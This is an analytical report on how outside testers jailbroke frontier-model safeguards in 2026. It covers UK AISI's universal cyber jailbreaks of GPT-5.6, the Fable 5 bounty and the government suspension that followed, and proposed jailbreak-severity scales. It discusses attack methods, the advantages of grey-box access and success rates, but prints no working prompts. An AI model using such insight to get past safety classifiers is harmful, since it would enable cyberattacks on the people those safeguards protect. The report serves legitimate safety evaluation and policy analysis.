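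The monitoring scores changed little between the two cards. In cybersecurity, the share of dangerous prompts caught rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, the share of dangerous answers caught fell from 81.0% to 79.8%, and the overall figure fell by one point. The test set consists of borderline cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had flagged, and synthetic examples, so blocking a newly found jailbreak need not change the scores. The small changes therefore don't mean that the fixes failed, but the scores also cannot show whether the fixes worked against anything beyond the jailbreaks that testers had reported.

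### How both outside results can be true

In the July card, OpenAI described the work of the private firms and of UK AISI in consecutive sections:

| | Four private firms | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | More than a month, from 3 June | Several rounds, no dates given |
| Inside information | Classifier labels in real time; the safety reasoner's written reasoning | The same, plus the exact wording of the policies |
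| Findings | Number and type not given | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| Position at launch | OpenAI had mitigated all findings | OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks; UK AISI expected similar ones |

The firms' result is about repairs, while UK AISI's is about how easily a skilled team finds the next jailbreak. The firms' result would be true however many jailbreaks they had found, and OpenAI published neither that number nor the hours they spent.

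Most of the contrast may therefore come from what OpenAI chose to report about each group. If asked, the firms might also have said they expected to find more. There could be real differences between the groups too. UK AISI knew exactly which help the policies allowed and which they prohibited, and its team may have been better at this kind of attack. But the firms had worked on several earlier OpenAI launches and knew the company's safeguards well. Outsiders can't tell which group had more success without the number of findings per hour.

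OpenAI also described its fixes differently, writing that all of the firms' findings "were mitigated before launch" but that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" UK AISI's jailbreaks. The second phrase describes an effort and does not necessarily mean that every fix succeeded.

Both results support only half of the claim about noticing and fixing failures, namely that OpenAI repairs flaws that cooperative testers report. The firms' result provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards hold against the attackers who matter, while UK AISI's is strong evidence that they don't hold against highly skilled attackers. OpenAI says it aims to make finding a universal jailbreak take considerable time and effort. A few hours of expert work does not meet that aim unless the testers' inside information made the job much easier.

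UK AISI's jailbreaks also worked for the long tasks that OpenAI most wants to block, including finding flaws and developing exploits. They appeared to leave Sol's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact, so the capability scores measured with safeguards reduced are a fair guide to what a successful attacker would get. OpenAI's automated search used far more computing power, and its best attack solved only 10% of tasks with the safeguards on. UK AISI's jailbreaks were probably better than anything that search found, though OpenAI gave no comparable percentage for them.

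The account of UK AISI's attacks comes from OpenAI. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog had no post about GPT-5.6's safeguards. A company has little reason to exaggerate how easily others broke its safeguards, so the main finding is credible. But the public still doesn't know how many rounds there were, how many hours each took, or how much of a long attack each jailbreak could complete.

Neither result shows whether the remaining harm is tolerable. OpenAI released the models knowing that UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. It justified the release by citing safeguards that a jailbreak alone does not remove, such as account bans and a rapid-response team, and its view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

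### What inside information does to the estimate

OpenAI stressed that real attackers would not see the classifier labels or the safety reasoner's thinking. This is the main reason to doubt that an ordinary attacker could repeat UK AISI's results within hours. An outsider whose request fails often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer, or whether the classifier reacted to the topic or to a particular phrase. A tester who sees the label and the reasoning knows which layer to work on next.

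Testers may also be exempt from penalties that a real attacker could face for repeated failed attempts, such as losing the account. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI switched off certain mitigations and enforcement measures for UK AISI so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately. OpenAI has not reported whether it did so again for GPT-5.6. If it did, the testers could fail repeatedly without risking their access.

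Both advantages let testers find a jailbreak in fewer hours than an attacker would need. Suppose a tester finds one in 10 hours, and inside information made the search ten times faster. An outsider would then need 100 hours. If the outsider also loses an account after each hour of suspicious activity and takes an hour to set up the next one, the total is about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. The factor of ten is invented, and OpenAI has not published a measurement of the real factor. It could measure it by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and showing the labels to only one team.

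Five weeks of work would deter many of the small, poorly funded groups on OpenAI's list of attackers. A state or a large criminal organisation could easily fund that work and put several people on it. So the answer about inside information is much stronger for some attackers than for others.

It also applies only to the search, since anyone who copies a published jailbreak can use it without ever seeing a classifier label.

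Automation could lower the cost of searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers who developed a similar technique would need more computing time but fewer hours from experts.

Inside information also cannot explain why UK AISI still succeeded after each repair. If the repairs had removed whole classes of weakness, later rounds should have been noticeably harder, even for testers with labels. They may have been, because "within hours" could mean two hours or twelve. OpenAI could publish how long each round took without revealing how any of the jailbreaks worked.

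The same access would have made a failed search very informative. If UK AISI had searched for weeks with access to labels, policies and the monitor's reasoning and found nothing, an ordinary attacker with the same skill would probably have done no better. Grey-box access is therefore the right choice for a developer that wants to find flaws. It makes the hours testers spent harder to interpret only when they succeed.

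### Fixes that outsiders did not check

UK AISI had attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5 in the spring. OpenAI reported in the model's April 2026 system card that the institute developed a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with many exchanges. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the result because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

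UK AISI broke one set of safeguards and later received a second, faulty set, while a third set protected the public model. The six-hour result applies to the first set. UK AISI's work doesn't show whether the updates made the public version much stronger or stopped only the reported jailbreak.

OpenAI had also hired external red-teamers, who helped confirm that later configurations resisted jailbreak strategies seen earlier. The final version blocked all of their verified, high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks. In biology, sustained attacks by experts got prohibited answers out of the model itself, but the classifier behind it detected the most serious cases, and the final version blocked those too. These checks are valuable because they covered the version that OpenAI released. However, they consisted largely of known attacks, whereas UK AISI could have looked for new ones. The cybersecurity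 result also excludes any findings that OpenAI could not reproduce or considered less serious.

OpenAI reported no configuration fault with GPT-5.6, but it also did not report that UK AISI had checked the released version after the last repairs. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, including in the last version it is known to have tested. The private firms worked through an endpoint that mirrored the product's behaviour, so their findings are relevant to what the public would get. OpenAI wrote that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but did not say that outsiders carry out those retests.

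Even a perfect retest at the launch on 9 July would soon have been out of date, because OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT on 6 August. The coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, the new models run behind the safeguards developed for the old ones. The card has no section on new attacks by outside testers.

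Reusing safeguards in this way may not be safe. In July, OpenAI said that patterns of internal activity differ between models, so it trains and tunes the classifiers that read those patterns separately for each model. OpenAI did not say in the August card whether it had retuned the classifiers for the new Sol. It did test the new model's own refusals. On cybersecurity requests drawn from real use, Sol's score for complying with the policy rose from 98.1% to 99.9%, while on synthetic requests it fell from 99.8% to 98.2%. In biology, its scores for avoiding unsafe answers improved slightly. These results are not alarming, but they cover only refusal training, whereas UK AISI had attacked all the safeguards together.

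### How long a jailbreak takes

Before GPT-5.5, UK AISI was already measuring how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as successful if the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later model took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new method.

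| System | Prohibited help sought | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The improvement in biology was probably real. If the testers had been equally likely to succeed in any hour against either model, chance would have produced a gap this large about one time in twenty. UK AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness, so developers who want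 stronger safeguards have to work on them directly.

Progress has been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a UK AISI researcher, gave an example in which a jailbreak took 5 hours for biology but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that models with freely downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Subjects differ partly because a developer can block most detailed questions about dangerous viruses without inconveniencing many people, whereas in cybersecurity defenders and attackers ask for much the same help.

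This makes the cybersecurity results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 hard to compare with the earlier times for biology. Six hours may well be a good result for cybersecurity if jailbreaks there used to take minutes. The published times did not clearly improve between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had added a new kind of classifier and carried out its largest search for jailbreaks. But the testers had also gained experience with OpenAI's systems. The time can stay the same if safeguards get stronger while attackers get more skilled, and Davies noted that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

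The time to a single success is only a rough measure. If the chance of success is again assumed to be the same in every hour, one success after six hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average time to success anywhere between about 1.6 and 237 hours. UK AISI might therefore have been lucky with GPT-5.5. Repeated successes narrow the range considerably. If a team succeeded after eight hours in each of four rounds, the average would lie between roughly 4 and 29 hours, provided that the repairs between rounds made no difference. This is why the results for GPT-5.6 are more worrying than the six hours for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI described them less precisely.

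UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it thinks strong ones on the most capable models can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. This argument fits GPT-5.6 because defenders could use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own software. How much time they gain depends on how soon someone outside the testing programme finds and shares a universal jailbreak.

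### Stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on the classifiers and other systems around the model, but with GPT-6 Astra it put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths.

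The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. OpenAI's Astra system card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several exchanges and differed considerably from those used in training. This is good evidence that the new training works on some unfamiliar attacks.

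An attacker with an 8.5% success rate per attempt can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 59% in ten attempts and 90% in 26. OpenAI accounts for this in its test with adaptive attackers, where the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* fail. In practice, attempts are not independent, and one success on one request is far from a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also ran these tests without the classifiers and other protections that surround Astra in public use. The results therefore cannot be converted into the number of hours that a team like UK AISI's would need to defeat the whole stack.

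Two other changes address weaknesses that the GPT-5.6 tests exposed. Astra refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so an attacker whose failed attempts attract attention will face a stricter model on the next try. This makes trial and error harder, particularly for outsiders who cannot see why an attempt failed. OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods to check that a new model has not reopened old gaps. These tests cover only known attacks, but they reduce the risk that a fix will be lost unnoticed when OpenAI replaces the model.

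OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 refer to "high-severity" jailbreaks, "universal" jailbreaks and "findings", and readers cannot tell how these categories overlap. With a common scale, a developer could report how many jailbreaks its testers found at each rating, how long each took to find and how many still worked on the released version.

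## Bounties that found nothing, and what came after release

The lack of a common scale had already led the US government and Anthropic to disagree in June 2026 about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it comes with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the flagged requests instead.

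Anthropic had kept the previous Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking skills, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on these classifiers. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". Three days later, it had to withdraw the model because of a jailbreak that it considered narrow.

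### What the bounty hunters attacked

In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, from task-specific ones, which unblock a single task. The company expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. To test them, it wrote realistic offensive tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that if the model failed, the cause would probably be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

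Anthropic ran the bounty with the security company Gray Swan, in a public and a private part. By 5 June the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates with roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. They were attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The safeguards were similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier but a different probe. A probe is a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and Anthropic trains one separately for each model.

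Only the private part of the bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. The public attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, and at that pace 2,000 submissions would take only 20 hours. The private submissions may well have taken longer, but the bounty's direct evidence about Fable 5 is probably much more limited than the figure of 1,000 hours suggests.

Other testers worked alongside the bounty:

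| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
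| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | None of the set tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Nothing |

On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put total testing time at thousands of hours, counting work by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff. Excluding the bounty, the outside efforts with published durations add up to a few weeks of work, so most of the remaining hours probably came from Anthropic's own teams or from testers whose hours it did not publish.

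UK AISI's result is the most informative in the table because a highly skilled team attacked the safeguards that the public would get. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

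The unnamed partner's zero is not directly comparable to UK AISI's less favorable result. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which developers can train their classifiers on, whereas UK AISI developed a new one.

### What a bounty can and cannot find

Anthropic lists several limits of the bounty. Unlike real attackers, participants had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 behind their usual safeguards. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

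Paying only for successes also makes participants likely to give up sooner on harder targets. Anthropic found the private bounty so difficult for participants that it continued the work with hourly pay, partly to keep them interested. A bounty for very strong safeguards may therefore attract too little effort to show how strong they are, and hourly pay is a sensible remedy.

The prize also determines what people look for. Gray Swan's participants had to get the model to carry out complete offensive tasks. They would probably have earned nothing for getting Fable 5 to point out a few minor flaws in a program, so they had little reason to try. But the finding that led to the suspension was of that kind.

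Anthropic had already had one search for jailbreaks fail and a later one succeed. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Nobody won the full reward of up to $15,000, which required getting detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions with one jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

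The second result does not contradict the first. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with up to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, or nearly four in the public demo. The demo had more participants, but it also used a version that blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, which had refused too many to be practical. Jailbreaks may have succeeded in the demo because more people tried, because the safeguards had become less strict, or both. Finding no universal jailbreak in a very strict system is therefore weak evidence about a more usable successor.

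New attack methods can also make an old result obsolete. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites a test Anthropic reported in January 2026, which found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A month later, UK AISI introduced its automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which the earlier testers could not have used. Anthropic partly covered this case for Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying UK AISI's technique to the similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak, although it got some answers to single questions.

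### Three days in public use

People began reporting jailbreaks almost immediately after the release. The security vendor 0DIN said that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the release. It did not say in the same passage what kinds of prohibited help they produced, and it benefits from finding many jailbreaks because it sells protection against them. When a researcher publicly claimed another jailbreak, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

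Reports of jailbreaks after release can be true even if the developer's tests were sound. Davies notes that a model may look robust in its system card and still produce toxic output that people quickly post online, because some kinds of request are much easier to unblock than others. Anthropic's bounty concerned serious cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produced an offensive joke would not have counted against its result.

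Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to report a jailbreak, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic and a partner in Project Glasswing, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

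Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to comply, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

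### The government's concern

The officials' case began with the capability of the underlying model. One told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the level that Mythos had set. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, while the same gap in a weak model's safeguards would expose little. On 12 June the officials knew that there was a gap, but probably not how far it extended.

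Delay would also have risked an attack on a bank or a power grid that could not be undone, whereas the government could lift a suspension once it knew more. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it. If the suspicion was correct, waiting several days for an analysis would have been dangerous.

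The officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said that a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

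This argument requires only that the safeguards on an unusually dangerous model had failed to an unknown extent, and that the developer was unwilling to pause while others measured the failure. It does not depend on a universal jailbreak. The directive was a less convincing response, because it applied to foreign nationals but not to American criminals, and it also shut out allies and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected.

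### Anthropic's case against a recall

Anthropic argued that the finding was too small to justify withdrawing a product. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the technique, in a demonstration it had reviewed, exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the directive contained no details.

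The company also pointed out that it had never promised perfect safeguards. It expected every safeguard in the industry to have narrow jailbreaks, and had designed its own to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect abuse quickly. It had begun keeping business customers' data for 30 days for that purpose, despite the commercial cost. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

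Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, supported this view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that defenders would normally ask, and that all AI models need to help defenders in this way. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government in later cases, Nolan reports. A developer that expects a shutdown after every reported flaw has a reason to commission fewer external tests or share fewer results.

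To support its case, Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same flaws as Fable 5. The post also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

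This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless. If Amazon's researchers chose code with simple flaws, any competent model would find them, whatever else the technique might have unblocked. To settle the question, a tester would have to apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

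### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks and trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6, this figure applies to only one known technique.

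The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this in order to restore the rest of the model's abilities, and said it would try to reduce the false alarms.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies this verdict to the new safeguards, but Anthropic's wording seems to cover both. If so, a government institute praised safeguards whose failure had led another part of the government to act. Anthropic is the only source for the verdict, and it did not publish how long CAISI tested, what inside information CAISI had or whether CAISI looked for variants of Amazon's technique. The retest by an outside body is reassuring, but without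 these details readers cannot judge how demanding it was.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards after significant jailbreaks so others could test them independently. It also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

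### Why both sides could accept the test result

Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked for most of the prohibited tasks. They did find two narrow jailbreaks, so another narrow one was unsurprising, and the government did not have to show that the bounty was wrong. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much harm a narrow jailbreak could do and about what should happen while that was uncertain.

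Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose the owner of the cookery assistant sets its dessert filter to block quiche as well, because quiche recipes resemble those for sweet tarts. Someone who gets a quiche recipe has bypassed the filter but still has no dessert recipe. Anthropic calls this kind of bypass a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak would produce one dessert recipe, and a universal one would produce recipes for most desserts.

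Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. That rating fits the flaws that Amazon's researchers found, because the detailed categories Anthropic published after the return count finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a demonstration even Haiku 4.5 can write poses little danger, but an official who saw the model produce something on the high-risk list also had reason for concern.

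### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, on which it had been working with its Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
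| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Much skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding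 CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other three axes and add up the points. Every scanner can now find the flaw, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even if the jailbreak works on the first try and anyone can look it up.

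On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because weaker models produced the same results. Someone who suspected that the technique could produce results that weaker models could not would give it at least one point for capability gain and then have to score the other criteria. Its breadth would probably also score above zero, because the technique had exposed several flaws. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the jailbroken model could do anything that widely available models could not, which testers could determine within days.

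Capability gain is a good measure of the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it depends on what other tools are available. When a competitor releases a stronger model, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe by this measure. If several companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its model adds little. Assessors would have to distinguish freely available tools from those that an attacker could reach only through another jailbreak. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include publicly deployed resources, so assessors could disagree about whether a public model with safeguards counts.

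CNAS proposed a different scale while Fable 5 was still offline. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting help is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the jailbreak). All but depth largely correspond to Anthropic's axes. Depth records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. That distinction was central to UK AISI's results for Fable 5, so the final CJS scale would be better if it included depth.

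CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing them and testing them on models from several companies. This would address the reliance on developers' own tests, which no scale can fix. In June, the developer carried out the published comparison that supported its own case, and the government published none.

### Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.6

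UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. When Anthropic released Fable 5, UK AISI had not yet found one that worked for long tasks in that model. It warned in Anthropic's system card that these interim results were not comparable with its tests of other models, so the difference does not show that Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

| | Fable 5, at release | GPT-5.6, at release |
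|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's time | A few hours, then about two days; testing continued | Several rounds of unpublished length |
| Single questions | Jailbreak within a few hours | Covered by the universal jailbreaks |
| Long tasks | Several steps at times; no reliable completion | Completed, in fields such as exploit development |
| Inside information | Not stated | Classifier labels, the monitor's reasoning and the policy wording |
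| Breadth of blocking | Fallback to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions | About ten times more potentially harmful activity blocked than before |

Access may explain much of the difference, since inside information probably sped up the search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If the same team attacked Fable 5 without such information, two days of partial success might reflect safeguards no stronger than OpenAI's. If the team had the same information both times, Fable 5 did much better. Anthropic could settle this by publishing what UK AISI could see.

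The hours are also hard to compare. UK AISI had to spend some of its two days with Fable 5 adapting its methods to long tasks. If it attacked GPT-5.6 afterwards, those methods may already have been ready. The Fable 5 results describe a first attempt in a short period before release, whereas the institute attacked GPT-5.6 over several rounds.

The companies' definitions of a jailbreak matter most for the shorter attacks. The jailbreak that UK AISI developed for Fable 5 within hours worked on single questions in more than one area. Depending on how many requests it covered, it might have passed the first of OpenAI's two checks, which used several sample requests, but failed Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak unblock most or all cyber tasks. The results for long tasks do not depend on these definitions, and GPT-5.6 did worse on those tasks.

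The two companies also prohibit different things. OpenAI allows ordinary users to look for flaws in code if a person leads the work, and blocks only activities such as large-scale autonomous searches and chained exploits. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 might therefore not have counted as a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. A developer that prohibits more will receive more reports of minor jailbreaks, even if its safeguards block the most dangerous uses equally well.

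Broad blocking also stops harmless work. Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 at launch, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, this happened with every task. Fable 5's figure of under 5% of sessions cannot be compared with GPT-5.6's tenfold increase, because the first counts ordinary sessions and the second counts potentially harmful activity. A fair ranking would compare how long a jailbreak takes at the same rate of false alarms, because any developer can strengthen its safeguards by blocking more harmless work.

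The available evidence slightly favours Fable 5 on long cyber tasks, mainly because a capable team had more than two days with Fable 5 and did not finish what it often finished within hours on GPT-5.6. It is not known how large the advantage is, or whether it would remain with equal access to both models.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models under equal conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood the test, so it did not show which had stronger safeguards. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had far better safeguards than some competitors. But UK AISI had already broken GPT-5.6's safeguards repeatedly, so withstanding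 this test does not mean that a model could resist the most skilled attackers.

### What later tests found

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models from outside, without inside information or human experts. An automated system attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to misinformation. A success counted only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies considered the answer harmful. On the two attack methods that Franco used against all three models, the results were:

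| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 426 | 15,652 | 2.72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 902 | 15,652 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 15,652 | 8.19% |

These successes were mostly narrow, each on a single request, so they do not contradict the bounty's result. Attacks that sought exploits or ransomware almost never worked on either Fable model, which partly supports that result in the bounty's field. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, which its new classifiers do not cover.

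Fable 5 blocked more requests than Opus 4.8, which explains some of its advantage but not all of it. Under one of the two methods, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, attacks succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Under the other method, Fable 5 was still clearly more robust when counting only attempts that drew a reply, with a success rate of 0.7% against 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

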